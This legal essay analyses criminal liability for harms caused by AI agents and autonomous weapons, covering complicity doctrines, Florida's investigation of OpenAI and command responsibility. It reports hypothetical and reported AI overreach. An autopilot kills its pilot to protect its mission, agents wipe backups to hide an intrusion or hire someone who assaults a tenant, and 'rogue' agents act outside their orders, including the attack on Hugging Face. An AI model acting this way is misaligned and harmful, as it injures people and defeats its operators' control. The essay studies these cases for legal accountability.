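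In California, a major participant in certain dangerous felonies, such as robbery, can still be convicted of murder if they showed reckless indifference to human life and someone died. Sheppard considers whether this rule could apply to a chatbot, which is indifferent to what its users do. She concludes that it couldn't, because the chatbot would first need the guilty mind required for the underlying felony.

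### Joint enterprise in England

From 1984 to 2016, English courts used a similar rule that required actual foresight. It came from *Chan Wing-Siu v The Queen* (1984), a Hong Kong case about three men who went to a flat with knives and killed a man there. As the UK Supreme Court later summarised the rule, if two people set out to commit one crime and one of them also committed another, his partner was guilty of both if he had foreseen that this might happen and carried on.

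The old rule required less fault of an accomplice to murder than of the killer. In England, a killer is guilty of murder only if he intended to kill or seriously injure someone. Under the old rule, a burglar who merely realised that his partner might stab the householder was guilty of the same murder as his partner and received the same mandatory life sentence. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, English courts are thought to have convicted almost 500 people of murder as accomplices between 2005 and 2013, though not necessarily all under this rule.

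In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court abandoned the rule that foreseeing a crime could be enough to make someone an accomplice to it. Ameen Jogee had stood at the door of a house shouting encouragement while his friend Mohammed Hirsi stabbed a man inside. The court held that an accomplice must intend to help or encourage the crime, and that foresight is only evidence of that intent, though sometimes strong evidence. A second jury convicted Jogee of manslaughter instead of murder. According to Counsel, the court was also not persuaded that the harsher rule had deterred anyone, and it noted that the rule kept causing trouble for trial judges and leading to appeals.

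The court said that it was correcting a wrong turn. *The Demise of "Parasitic Accessorial Liability"* (2016) disputes the court's account of the history, using cases going back to 1553, and describes the decision as a substantive reform by judges. Later that year, Australia's High Court refused to follow *Jogee*, so the old approach still has defenders. They argue that people who knowingly join a dangerous criminal plan should be held responsible for what results.

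*Jogee* counts against convicting developers of hacking merely because they foresaw that an AI agent might hack. If the staff in BREAK-IN expected an intrusion, a jury could treat that as evidence of intent, but could not convict them of hacking without finding intent. *Jogee* is a weaker objection to a separate offence of recklessly releasing a dangerous AI agent, because staff convicted of that offence would be condemned only for recklessness.

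### Joint criminal enterprise in international law

International courts have dealt with groups whose members commit atrocities beyond the agreed plan. Duško Tadić belonged to an armed group that attacked the Bosnian village of Jaskići as part of a campaign to drive out non-Serbs. Five men died. In *Prosecutor v. Tadić* (1999), appeal judges at the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him even though the court could not establish that he had killed any of them.

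Under the extended form of joint criminal enterprise, a member of a group with a common criminal purpose is guilty of a further crime if it was foreseeable that someone might commit it and the member willingly took that risk. The further crime need not be probable, though the tribunal later said the possibility had to be substantial enough to be foreseeable to the accused.

The tribunal allowed prosecutors to use the doctrine for genocide, which otherwise requires an intent to destroy a group. Critics objected that someone could then be guilty of genocide without wanting any group destroyed. In 2010, judges at the Cambodian court trying Khmer Rouge leaders refused to apply the extended form because they found too little support for it in the international law of the 1970s. The statute of the International Criminal Court does not mention the extended form, and many lawyers think the statute's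 stricter intent requirements rule it out.

This doctrine would be easier to adapt to machines than the rule in *Chan Wing-Siu*. In *Prosecutor v. Brđanin* (2007), the same tribunal held that the person who physically carries out a crime need not belong to the group if a member used that person to further the common purpose. A prosecutor could argue that a member can use an autonomous weapon in the same way. Suppose several officers agree to expel the people of a town and send armed drones to frighten them away, knowing that the drones sometimes fire on crowds. If the drones kill civilians, the officers' position is much like Tadić's. But an officer who lawfully deploys the same drones against enemy tanks shares no criminal purpose with anyone. Whether that officer is guilty as a superior who failed to act depends on the law of command responsibility.

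### Excess in continental European law

German law starts from the opposite rule. Each participant is responsible only for what their own intent covers, and anything more is an excess (*Exzess*) for which only the person who committed it is responsible. If two men agree to beat someone up and one unexpectedly pulls out a gun and kills the victim, the other is not guilty of murder.

Conditional intent is enough, so the rule is less lenient than it sounds. A participant who saw that the partner might shoot, and accepted that possibility, intended the killing in this sense. Even without such intent, someone who joins in a beating can be guilty of causing bodily harm resulting in death, a separate and less serious offence than murder, if the death was foreseeable.

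Italian law extends liability further. Under Article 116 of the criminal code, a participant is also guilty of a crime outside the agreed plan if it resulted from their own act or omission. The sentence is lower if that crime is more serious than the one they wanted. In 1965, Italy's Constitutional Court upheld the article on condition that the other crime was a foreseeable development of the planned one. The lower sentence partly addresses the criticism of English law in *Jogee*, although the participant is still convicted of a crime they did not intend.

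Under German law, a person can be an accomplice if the principal offender intentionally commits an unlawful act, even if the principal is not blameworthy. Someone can therefore be an accomplice to a crime by a 13-year-old, who is too young for a German court to punish. But the German code, like the American one, is about acts by people, so an AI agent is not a principal offender even if it acts intentionally when it pursues a goal. Nerantzi and Sartor did not mean their technical notion of machine intention to make software an offender.

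### Carrying the excess rules over to AI agents

In all of these systems, the partners begin with a plan to commit a crime. Luparello's friends were supposed to threaten or hurt someone, and Tadić's group was driving people from their homes. The people in the three test cases began with a lawful plan to test software, sell insurance or run a chemical plant, so these rules would not make them liable for a human employee's excess, let alone an AI agent's.

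The rules come closer to applying when a user tells an AI agent to commit a crime and it also commits a more serious one. Suppose a man gives an agent a stolen password and tells it to read a rival company's email. The agent does so, then wipes the company's backups to hide the intrusion. If a human hacker had done this for him, an American court might treat the wiping as a natural and probable consequence of the intrusion. With an AI agent, there is no principal offender, but the court hardly needs one, because the man intentionally arranged the unauthorised access. If he was reckless about the damage, he may be directly guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

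Gabriel Hallevy's 2010 article *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* proposed extending the natural and probable consequences doctrine to AI. This model, the second of his three, covers an offence that the system's programmer or user did not intend but should have foreseen. The other two are innocent agency and the guilt of the machine itself. The models can overlap, so a programmer and a machine could be guilty of the same crime.

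Hallevy illustrates the second model with an automatic pilot programmed to protect its mission. When the human pilot sees a storm coming and tries to turn back, the system treats this as a threat to the mission and kills the pilot, for instance by cutting off the air supply. This is an early description of overreach, because the system killed to complete its task although nobody had programmed it to kill.

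Hallevy then distinguishes two kinds of programmer. One who had no criminal plan and was merely negligent can be guilty only of an offence for which negligence is enough. If the programmer planned a crime, such as a robbery, and the system went further and killed someone, the programmer is guilty of the killing as if they had intended it.

The treatment of the negligent programmer is fair, but it adds little to existing law. It would cover an honest developer or deployer only where a negligence offence already does, as in DEATH but not in BREAK-IN.

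The model does make a difference for the criminal programmer, but it revives the part of the doctrine that California abolished for murder. The objection in *Jogee* was that the accomplice had too little fault for a murder conviction, and the accomplice is no more at fault when the partner is a machine. Hallevy's defenders could reply that a machine's decision is less likely than a human partner's to break the chain of causation, but that does not answer an objection about fault.

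### A developer and a reckless deployer

Complicity becomes much more useful when a human involved is guilty of a crime. The managers in DEATH may be guilty of manslaughter. If another company sold them the AI agent, that company might be their accomplice.

Under section 2.06(4) of the Model Penal Code, a person can be an accomplice to a crime that causes an unintended death. The accomplice must have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the dangerous conduct, but for the death needs only the level of fault that the offence requires. The Pennsylvania General Assembly has enacted the rule in almost the same words. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-223* gives the example of a passenger who urges a driver to go faster, ignoring a known risk to pedestrians. If the car kills a pedestrian, the passenger can be guilty of reckless homicide along with the driver.

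Courts had reached this result before the code existed. In *State v. McVay* (1926), a passenger steamer's boiler exploded in Rhode Island and killed people on board. Prosecutors charged the captain and the engineer with manslaughter and a man named Kelley as their accessory, alleging that he had told them to sail although he knew the boiler was worn out and unsafe. Kelley argued that nobody can be an accessory before the fact to an unplanned killing. The state's Supreme Court disagreed, because a person can deliberately order a dangerous voyage without wanting anyone to die.

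This case is very close to DEATH, with an AI agent in place of the boiler. A director who read the trial results and still told the managers to put the agent into service could be the managers' accomplice. So could an outside developer whose engineer saw the overrides and, at the managers' request, disconnected a cut-off because it kept stopping production. The managers' own decision might protect the developer from a charge of causing the death, but it would not prevent complicity, which exists to deal with people who help others carry out their own decisions.

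The developer's liability depends largely on how the court describes the conduct. The developer certainly meant to help the managers run a plant with an AI agent, but it may not have had the purpose of helping them run it without a cut-off, particularly if it instructed customers in the manual to install one. A developer that sells a general-purpose agent to thousands of businesses, and has never heard of this plant, has an even stronger defence. In practice, the rule applies to suppliers who are closely involved with a particular customer.

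The rule is also limited to offences defined by a result, so it cannot make the developer in FRAUD an accomplice merely for being reckless about its customer's dishonesty. The Marshall Islands' code, as published by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, goes further than the American model by also covering someone who knows that another person means to commit an offence and knowingly gives substantial help. Under that rule, or English law, the developer could be liable if it learned that the firm's managers were letting the agent lie to customers and went on supplying it.

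The criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish asked in *Reckless Complicity* (1997) why recklessness should not be enough for complicity more generally. A man might lend his gun to a furious friend, knowing that the friend may well shoot someone. If the friend then commits murder, the lender is not an accomplice under the Model Penal Code, because helping with a killing was not his purpose. He may also not have caused the death in the legal sense, because the friend freely chose to shoot. Yet a person who kills someone by driving recklessly can go to prison for manslaughter, and the lender seems no less culpable.

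The usual reply is that shopkeepers, landlords and software companies would have to investigate their customers. Requiring the risk to be unjustifiable removes part of this worry, since selling kitchen knives plainly isn't an unjustifiable risk. But businesses might still turn away people who looked suspicious, many of whom would be innocent. There is also something wrong with calling the gun's owner a murderer.

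New York has a compromise that avoids this. A person is guilty of criminal facilitation if they provide the means for a felony, believing it probable that they are helping someone who intends to commit a crime. The basic offence is only a misdemeanour. It would suit a developer in FRAUD whose staff believed that the firm's managers were probably cheating customers, but who did not want them to succeed. It would not apply in BREAK-IN, because no human there intended to commit a crime.

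### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. The accused, a student named Phoenix Ikner, had been using ChatGPT. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, the state says he asked it which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busy. Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026) adds that his last question was about his shotgun's safety mechanism.

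Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI a year later. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) relies on complicity. Under Florida law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. Prosecutors subpoenaed the company's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm people and on when to report possible crimes to the police. They also demanded organisational charts and a list of the employees who worked on ChatGPT. Uthmeier later expanded the investigation to include the killing of two University of South Florida students, whose accused killer had also asked the chatbot questions.

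This is a case of alleged misuse rather than overreach, and ChatGPT answered questions but did not act by itself. The case is relevant here because, if the allegations against Ikner are true, there was a human principal offender, which BREAK-IN lacks.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could have found in public sources, and did not encourage anything illegal. The company also says that it contacted the police about the account after the shooting (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). The public availability of the answers is a weaker defence than it sounds, because help does not have to be secret or indispensable. For example, a friend who looks up a bank's opening hours for a robber, knowing what they are for, has helped with the robbery.

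Uthmeier says that if ChatGPT were a person, he would charge it with murder. He may be right about the hypothetical person, at least if the conversation made the plan obvious, because that person would have understood the plan and chosen to answer. In law, ChatGPT doesn't have that state of mind, and no OpenAI employee had it merely because the software answered. To convict an employee as an accomplice, prosecutors would need to show that the employee intended to help with the shooting, and evidence of that is very hard to imagine.

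Sheppard expects developers to defend themselves with *Lauria*, since they have no stake in their users' crimes and don't want those crimes to succeed. That defence is good but not perfect, because *Lauria* concerned a misdemeanour and the court left open whether knowledge alone might sometimes be enough for a felony. A developer whose staff read a user's plan for a massacre and left the account open could not rely on the case with much confidence. But nobody has reported that OpenAI's staff read Ikner's conversations before the shooting.

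An attack in British Columbia in February 2026, in which eight people died, shows what closer knowledge might look like. The alleged shooter had discussed gun violence with ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account months before the attack, but the user opened another. Michigan Public cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees had considered alerting the police and the company decided against it. But deciding not to report someone is different from helping them, and would be a crime only if the company had a legal duty to report.

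Uthmeier has described a theory of recklessness more than one of complicity. He wants to find out who "knew what, designed what, or should have done what", and to hold people accountable if they knew that such tragedies might happen and kept the business running. Experts quoted in The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) consider recklessness and negligence the most plausible charges. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, says that in practice prosecutors would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risk and did not take it seriously enough. The subpoenas might produce such documents.

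But a charge of recklessly causing the deaths raises the question of causation again, because the gunman chose to shoot. The Michigan courts accepted such a charge against the Crumbleys, who knew a great deal about one boy, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar at Stanford's Hoover Institution, expects criminal liability to be hard to establish, and asks how far people want AI companies to monitor their conversations and guess who is planning a crime.

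Florida had not publicly announced charges against OpenAI by early December 2026. The investigation was under way on September 8, when Uthmeier called for new laws (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). Ikner's trial will not begin until June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*). Prosecutors can charge an accomplice before Ikner is convicted, but they would have to prove his crime.

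Florida also has a civil case, which is easy to confuse with the criminal one. On June 1, the state sued OpenAI and its chief executive, accusing them of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while hiding serious risks (PBS NewsHour, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks*, 2026). Uthmeier's September request to stop OpenAI's development is part of that lawsuit, according to WFSU's *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development* (2026). OpenAI has separately asked a federal court to dismiss three private suits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports the company's argument that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information.

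### What the Supreme Court requires of suppliers

Two recent US Supreme Court decisions would help OpenAI, although both were civil cases. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an attack by the Islamic State group that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the group. The companies knew in general terms that it had used their platforms to recruit and raise money, but the court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", as Just Security quotes it. The companies had treated the terrorists like everyone else, and their algorithms recommended content regardless of what it was.

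In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun manufacturers for helping dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers supplying its drug cartels. Mexico alleged that the companies knew some dealers were doing this and kept supplying them. The court again ruled unanimously for the defendants. It held that Mexico had not identified particular criminal dealers whom the manufacturers had chosen to help, and that failing to police an industry does not make a company complicit in its crimes.

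The second decision matters more to prosecutors. A federal statute protects gun manufacturers from most lawsuits, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had aided violations of criminal law. Justice Kagan's opinion therefore applied the ordinary federal law of criminal complicity. The opinion does not bind a Florida court interpreting Florida's statute, but the court would probably find it persuasive.

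A supplier can still be liable if it actively supports a customer's crime. *Smith & Wesson* distinguished *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company sold a small-town doctor enough morphine for about 400 doses a day and encouraged him to buy more. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conspiracy conviction. Just Security finds a similar contrast between the classified-advertising site Backpage and the delivery company FedEx. Backpage's staff disguised advertisements for prostitution by editing them, and coached the advertisers. Two executives pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. Prosecutors accused FedEx of shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings. FedEx had treated the pharmacies like other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case during the trial.

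Just Security concludes that three things can reveal a supplier's purpose: how detailed its help was, whether the help mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company shaped its business around them. A chatbot's answers to a gunman are far more detailed and personal than anything FedEx or Twitter provided. That detail would be strong evidence of purpose if a human had written the answers, but because software wrote them, it shows what the product can do, and prosecutors would have to look for purpose in people's decisions about the product. A company that advertised a chatbot to fraudsters and trained it on successful scams would look like Backpage, while one that sells everyone the same general-purpose system looks more like FedEx, even if its safeguards are poor.

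### When an AI agent hires people

Humans can also work for the AI agent. Krook quotes a RentAHuman listing for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to the user at the door of a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. A worker who accepted could not tell whether the delivery was genuine or a distraction to help a thief, and so would not be an accomplice to any theft.

Krook also considers a user who gives a team of AI agents a criminal goal. The agents hire several people, who each see only a small part of the plan. Dividing the work this way makes the crime harder to investigate, but the legal answer is fairly simple if the police find the user. The user intended the crime and is guilty of it as a principal offender acting through innocent agents. If one of the workers understood the plan, that worker may be a principal offender and the user an accomplice. In another of Krook's scenarios, the user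 is anonymous and nobody knows what they wanted. The prosecutor then lacks evidence, and new rules on complicity would not provide it.

In the most difficult case, the worker is guilty and the user is innocent. Suppose a landlord gives an AI agent a credit card and asks it to get an apartment ready for a new tenant by Friday. The old tenant refuses to leave, so the agent hires a man to frighten her, and he knowingly breaks her arm. This case has a human principal offender, who was paid with the landlord's money. But the landlord is not complicit, because the landlord did not intend to help with an assault.

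If the landlord knew that the agent had hired thugs before, he was reckless. Section 2.06(4) still would not make him an accomplice, because he never had the purpose of helping anyone threaten or attack the tenant. He would become an accomplice if he saw the agent's message to the man in time, understood it and approved the payment.

Krook would close some of these gaps by making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards, and by making developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. The bypassing offence would cover users who unlock an AI agent in order to commit crimes, but not the landlord, who bypassed no safeguard. It might also cover the laboratory in BREAK-IN, which switched off the safeguards for its test, so a legislature would need an exception for legitimate research. The laboratory's guilt would then depend on how carefully it ran the test, which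 is a question of recklessness rather than complicity.

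## Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, courts convict superiors, such as military commanders, who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Unlike complicity, the doctrine doesn't require the superior to have helped or encouraged the crime. It seems to suit people who deploy AI agents, since it deals with someone who sends others into action, has reason to expect them to break the rules and doesn't stop them. Some international lawyers have therefore tried to apply it to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention.

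Treaties word the doctrine differently, but Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, identifies the basic elements they share. A prosecutor must prove that:

- The defendant was a superior with effective control over subordinates.
- The subordinates committed an international crime, or were about to.
- The superior knew this, or had a degree of fault that the law accepts instead of knowledge.
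- The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish it.

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. A general whose troops have stopped obeying may lack it, while a militia leader with no official rank may have it.

### *Yamashita* and *Čelebići*

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944 until Japan's surrender. American prosecutors listed 123 acts by his troops, including the killing or mistreatment of more than 25,000 civilians in Batangas province. They charged him with failing to control his men and did not allege that he had ordered or committed any of these acts. A US military commission sentenced him to death.

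In *In re Yamashita* (February 1946), a majority of the US Supreme Court let General Yamashita's conviction stand, holding that a commander must take whatever measures are within his power and appropriate in the circumstances to protect civilians and prisoners. The Americans hanged Yamashita later that month.

Justice Frank Murphy wrote in dissent that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's communications and organisation, and were now condemning him for losing control of his troops. The majority replied that nobody had argued the commission blamed Yamashita for failing to do things beyond his control. Justice Wiley Rutledge, in a dissent reproduced on the history website PHDN, pointed out that the majority never said whether a commander had to know about the crimes.

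Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, superiors can be responsible for a breach if they knew of it or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that it was happening, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed both points in a case about Čelebići, a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees in 1992. In 1998, the trial judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp, and acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who had coordinated local forces but had no effective control over the camp. In 2001, the appeal judges held that superiors who did not know about crimes are responsible only if information available to them would have put them on notice. Superiors can be responsible even if they never read that information, but they have no general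 duty to look for it.

### Military and civilian superiors

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has separate rules for military and civilian superiors. A military commander is responsible if he or she knew about the crimes or "should have known" in the circumstances. A civilian superior must have known or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes. The crimes must also have concerned activities within the civilian's effective responsibility and control.

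The standards differ most when a superior is careless. Suppose troops are killing prisoners, and their superior does not know.

| Standard | A clear report lies unread on the superior's desk | No report exists because the superior never asked for any |
|---|---|---|
| *Čelebići*: had information giving notice | Enough | Not enough |
| Article 28, military: should have known | Enough | Can be enough |
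| Article 28, civilian: consciously disregarded clear information | Usually not enough | Not enough |

The military standard is a form of negligence, which is unusual for such serious crimes. Critics object that a commander who carelessly failed to notice a genocide could share the guilt of the people who planned it. One answer is that commanders are guilty of neglecting their own duty, not of their subordinates' crimes. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal took that view in *Halilović* (2005). But Article 28 makes superiors responsible "for" the crimes, and according to Spadaro, most scholars and judges accept that reading.

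### The *Bemba* appeal

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese rebel movement that sent troops to the Central African Republic in October 2002 to defend its president. Some of the troops murdered, raped and looted. As *Prosecutor v. Bemba* records, the ICC's trial judges unanimously convicted him in March 2016. They found that he had effective control over the troops although he was in another country for most of the operation.

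The appeal judgment, ICC (2018), lists eight ways Bemba responded to the reports, including an inquiry, a court martial and an offer to work with the United Nations. The trial judges considered these inadequate, partly because only seven soldiers had faced trial, and only for stealing minor items and small sums. They thought he could have supervised the troops better, replaced officers or moved units away from civilians. They also called withdrawing the troops a key measure. Bemba had first considered this in November 2002, but the troops did not leave until March 2003.

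In June 2018, the ICC's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba by three votes to two. *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018) quotes their ruling that judges cannot fault a commander's measures "merely because of shortfalls in their execution". The ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* says the majority criticised the trial judges for underestimating the limits a "remote commander" faced in investigating crimes abroad. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* warns that leaders could use distance to avoid their duties.

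People who run AI agents are almost always remote in this sense, since the agent may act on computers thousands of miles away. But distance is a poor excuse if they can read the agent's logs and stop it from their desks. Bemba's argument would be more useful to someone whose agent was operating inside an enemy network and could no longer receive messages.

### Whether an AI agent can be a subordinate

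*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) makes the most detailed argument for extending the doctrine. The weapons it discusses attack computer networks and closely resemble the AI agent in BREAK-IN. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that soldiers are subordinates because they work within an organised system of command that limits their decisions without dictating all of them, and that an autonomous weapon can work within the same system.

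The trial judges in *Bemba* listed ten signs of effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias find that most of them can apply to an autonomous weapon, because a commander can give it orders, change its mission, monitor it, replace it and withdraw it.

Spadaro replies that commanders make the same kinds of decisions about all their weapons. They can withdraw a tank, for example, but nobody calls it a subordinate. Other signs on the list make sense only for human beings, such as the power to promote troops or a leader's role in representing their ideology. She argues that control over a tool is different in kind from control over people. Soldiers have legal duties of their own, and each person in a chain of command must answer for how they use the authority they receive, neither of which is true of a weapon.

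Spadaro is right about the existing law. Article 28 of the Rome Statute refers to "forces" and "subordinates", and the Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve doubts in the defendant's favour. The comparison with a tank is less convincing as an argument against changing the law, because a tank cannot work out how to carry out a broad order.

In a 2017 proposal that Spadaro discusses, Peter Margulies sets out a standard of "dynamic diligence", which would require commanders to keep reviewing an autonomous weapon's performance and adjusting its limits. This is good practice, but Spadaro doubts that such reforms are necessary and fears they would make anyone supposedly in control of a weapon guilty whenever something went wrong. Courts could avoid that result by convicting only commanders who had failed to carry out the reviews, but the offence would then be careless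 supervision of a weapon, and describing the weapon as a subordinate would add little.

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue that judges should recognise AI systems as "digital subordinates" without waiting for a new treaty. They would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders, because these people influence which targets a system selects. Their main examples are Gospel and Lavender, which Israeli forces have used in Gaza to recommend targets. According to press reports they cite, Lavender initially marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as possible militants, with an error rate of up to 10%.

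Scharf and Bazzy acknowledge that these systems advise human beings. An officer who approves a strike that Lavender recommended is already a subordinate, so the officer's commander has a duty to supervise that decision whether or not the law also treats Lavender as a subordinate. The proposal would matter more where no human approves the strike.

Treating developers as commanders is harder to justify. A programmer may strongly influence whom a system marks as a target but have no power to stop an attack. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that international courts have consistently refused to treat influence, however strong, as effective control. They would therefore exclude manufacturers and developers from command responsibility, and include a programmer outside the chain of command only in the very exceptional case where the programmer and the military commander jointly controlled the weapon.

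### Crimes without a guilty mind

A superior is responsible only if a subordinate committed a crime, and Spadaro argues that every element of that crime must be present, including the mental one. An AI agent has no guilty mind in law, so it cannot commit the crime needed to hold its supposed commander responsible. Complicity fails for the same reason when the only possible principal offender is an AI agent.

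The first of Buchan and Tsagourias's two answers is that a weapon might meet the Rome Statute's definition of knowledge, which is awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. A weapon's software can register that a target is present and predict that an attack will destroy it. But the drafters probably did not mean to include a machine that only records and predicts, because knowledge in international criminal law is a test of whether a person is culpable.

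They prefer their second answer, that the prohibited act alone is enough. If a soldier with a severe mental illness starts shooting civilians, the soldier may have an excuse, but the commander still has to stop the shooting. By analogy, a commander should have to stop a weapon from attacking civilians even though the weapon cannot be culpable.

Spadaro responds that excuses arise only in exceptional cases, whereas a machine always lacks a guilty mind. That does not fully answer the analogy, because a commander's duty to protect civilians does not depend on how rare such attacks are. A better objection is that the physical act alone often doesn't show that a crime occurred. If a soldier honestly mistakes a bus for a tank and fires, killing civilians, the soldier has not committed the war crime of intentionally attacking civilians, and the commander is not responsible for one. If the act alone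 were enough for machines, a commander could be guilty when a weapon mistook the bus for a tank but not when a soldier did.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, which can protect the superiors of human operators. Suppose an operator launches an autonomous weapon, reasonably expecting it to attack a tank, and it attacks a bus. The operator has not committed a war crime, so the operator's superior cannot be responsible for failing to prevent one. The "should have known" standard lowers the fault required of a military commander, but not of the subordinate.

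### What it would mean to punish an AI agent

Spadaro also points out that commanders cannot discipline a weapon or hand it over to prosecutors. She thinks reprogramming or deactivating it hardly serves any of the purposes of punishment. This may go slightly too far, since deactivating a machine does stop it from causing more harm, but it is hard to see how deactivation could be retribution.

Buchan and Tsagourias reply that Article 28 requires commanders to "repress" crimes, a word that the trial judges in *Bemba* defined broadly enough to include restraining someone. A commander could restrain a weapon by correcting the fault or taking it out of service. This is a reasonable reading of Article 28, but it would not work under the statute of the Yugoslavia tribunal, which referred to punishing "the perpetrators".

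After a weapon fails, Scharf and Bazzy would have commanders investigate its records and discipline the humans responsible. That makes sense if an engineer ignored a known defect. But if everyone took proper care, there would be nobody to discipline, and a commander under pressure to punish someone might choose a scapegoat.

A new commander may inherit a weapon that has already attacked civilians. International courts have generally held that superiors are not responsible for crimes committed before they took control. Buchan and Tsagourias would still require the new commander to repair or retire the weapon. This disagreement matters less if the commander reads the records and sends the weapon out unrepaired, because the new commander is then responsible for the risk of another attack.

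### Less control, less responsibility

Even if courts accepted an AI agent as a subordinate, they would still need proof of effective control, which is the main difficulty with applying the doctrine to overreach. Evidence that an agent has disregarded its instructions helps prove that its operators should have expected trouble, but it also suggests that they could not control it. The trial judges in *Bemba* treated disregard of a commander's orders as a sign that effective control was lacking.

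Buchan and Tsagourias try to limit the problem by distinguishing disobedience from a difference in how a weapon processes information. A cyber weapon that attacks a hospital's network because it misidentified the network as military is still carrying out its order, so the commander may still have effective control. But they concede that a commander has no effective control over a "rogue" weapon that pursues its own goal outside the framework of command.

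An AI agent that exceeds its instructions can resemble either a mistaken weapon or a rogue one. The attack on Hugging Face looks more like the rogue case, because the agents had classed it as outside their task. If similar agents attacked a hospital during a war, the argument for command responsibility would fail, even though this is one of the cases where people would most want someone held responsible.

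The best argument that a superior has effective control over an AI agent is that they can decide whether to deploy it, keep it running or withdraw it, even if they cannot control each action. The *Bemba* trial judges treated the power to send troops into action and withdraw them as one sign of effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias add that reasonable commanders would not deploy a weapon if they could not control it, could not reliably predict its behaviour or had not tested it.

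The strength of this reply depends on when the superior could still act. Suppose an officer sends out armed drones, and one attacks an ambulance. The officer reads the report that evening but sends the same drones out the next morning, and they hit another ambulance. The officer could have prevented the second attack by grounding the drones, so it is reasonable to say the officer had control over it, though the other elements of the doctrine would remain a problem.

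Causation may even be simpler with a drone than with human troops, because keeping the drone in its hangar would have prevented its attack, while it is often hard to know whether soldiers would have obeyed another order. Article 28 requires the crimes to result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control, and judges in *Bemba* disagreed about how close that link must be.

Some weapons cannot be recalled after launch. Buchan and Tsagourias describe Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear facility. The facility's network was not connected to the internet, so once Stuxnet was inside, its operators could not communicate with it. Someone who launches such a weapon controls the launch but nothing afterwards. In an early decision in *Bemba*, ICC judges said that a superior must have effective control at least when the crimes are about to happen, which may be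 weeks after the launch.

The natural charge against an officer who launches a weapon that nobody can recall is a war crime committed through the launch itself. Counting the launch as effective control would make anyone who fires an unguided rocket the rocket's superior, and would add nothing to the ordinary rules about using weapons. But if the launch does not count, an officer could avoid command responsibility by choosing such a weapon. Murphy's sympathy for Yamashita, whose enemies destroyed his control, would be misplaced here because this officer gave up control voluntarily.

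### Recklessness in war crimes

A direct charge does not require a subordinate, but it usually requires more fault than command responsibility. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines a weapon that is supposed to attack tanks but attacks a bus full of civilians, while its operator fails to stop it. An operator who wanted this, or was practically certain it would happen, has enough fault for a war crime. It is harder to say what should happen to an operator who saw a risk to civilians and let the attack continue.

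The mental state required for criminal liability depends on the treaty. Additional Protocol I covers certain "wilful" attacks, which lawyers have interpreted to include reckless ones. The Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Bo explains that this standard excludes recklessness, but lawyers disagree about whether it includes conditional intent (foreseeing the harm and accepting it). In *Lubanga* (2014), the ICC's appeal judges required virtual certainty that a future event would occur.

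An operator who knows that one attack in ten will hit the wrong target is far from virtually certain that the next one will. A commander who authorises 1,000 attacks can be virtually certain that some will hit the wrong target, but a court would have to decide whether this statistical knowledge counts as intent to attack civilians. The United Kingdom has ratified both treaties and the United States has ratified neither, so the outcome may also depend on where the trial takes place and on national law.

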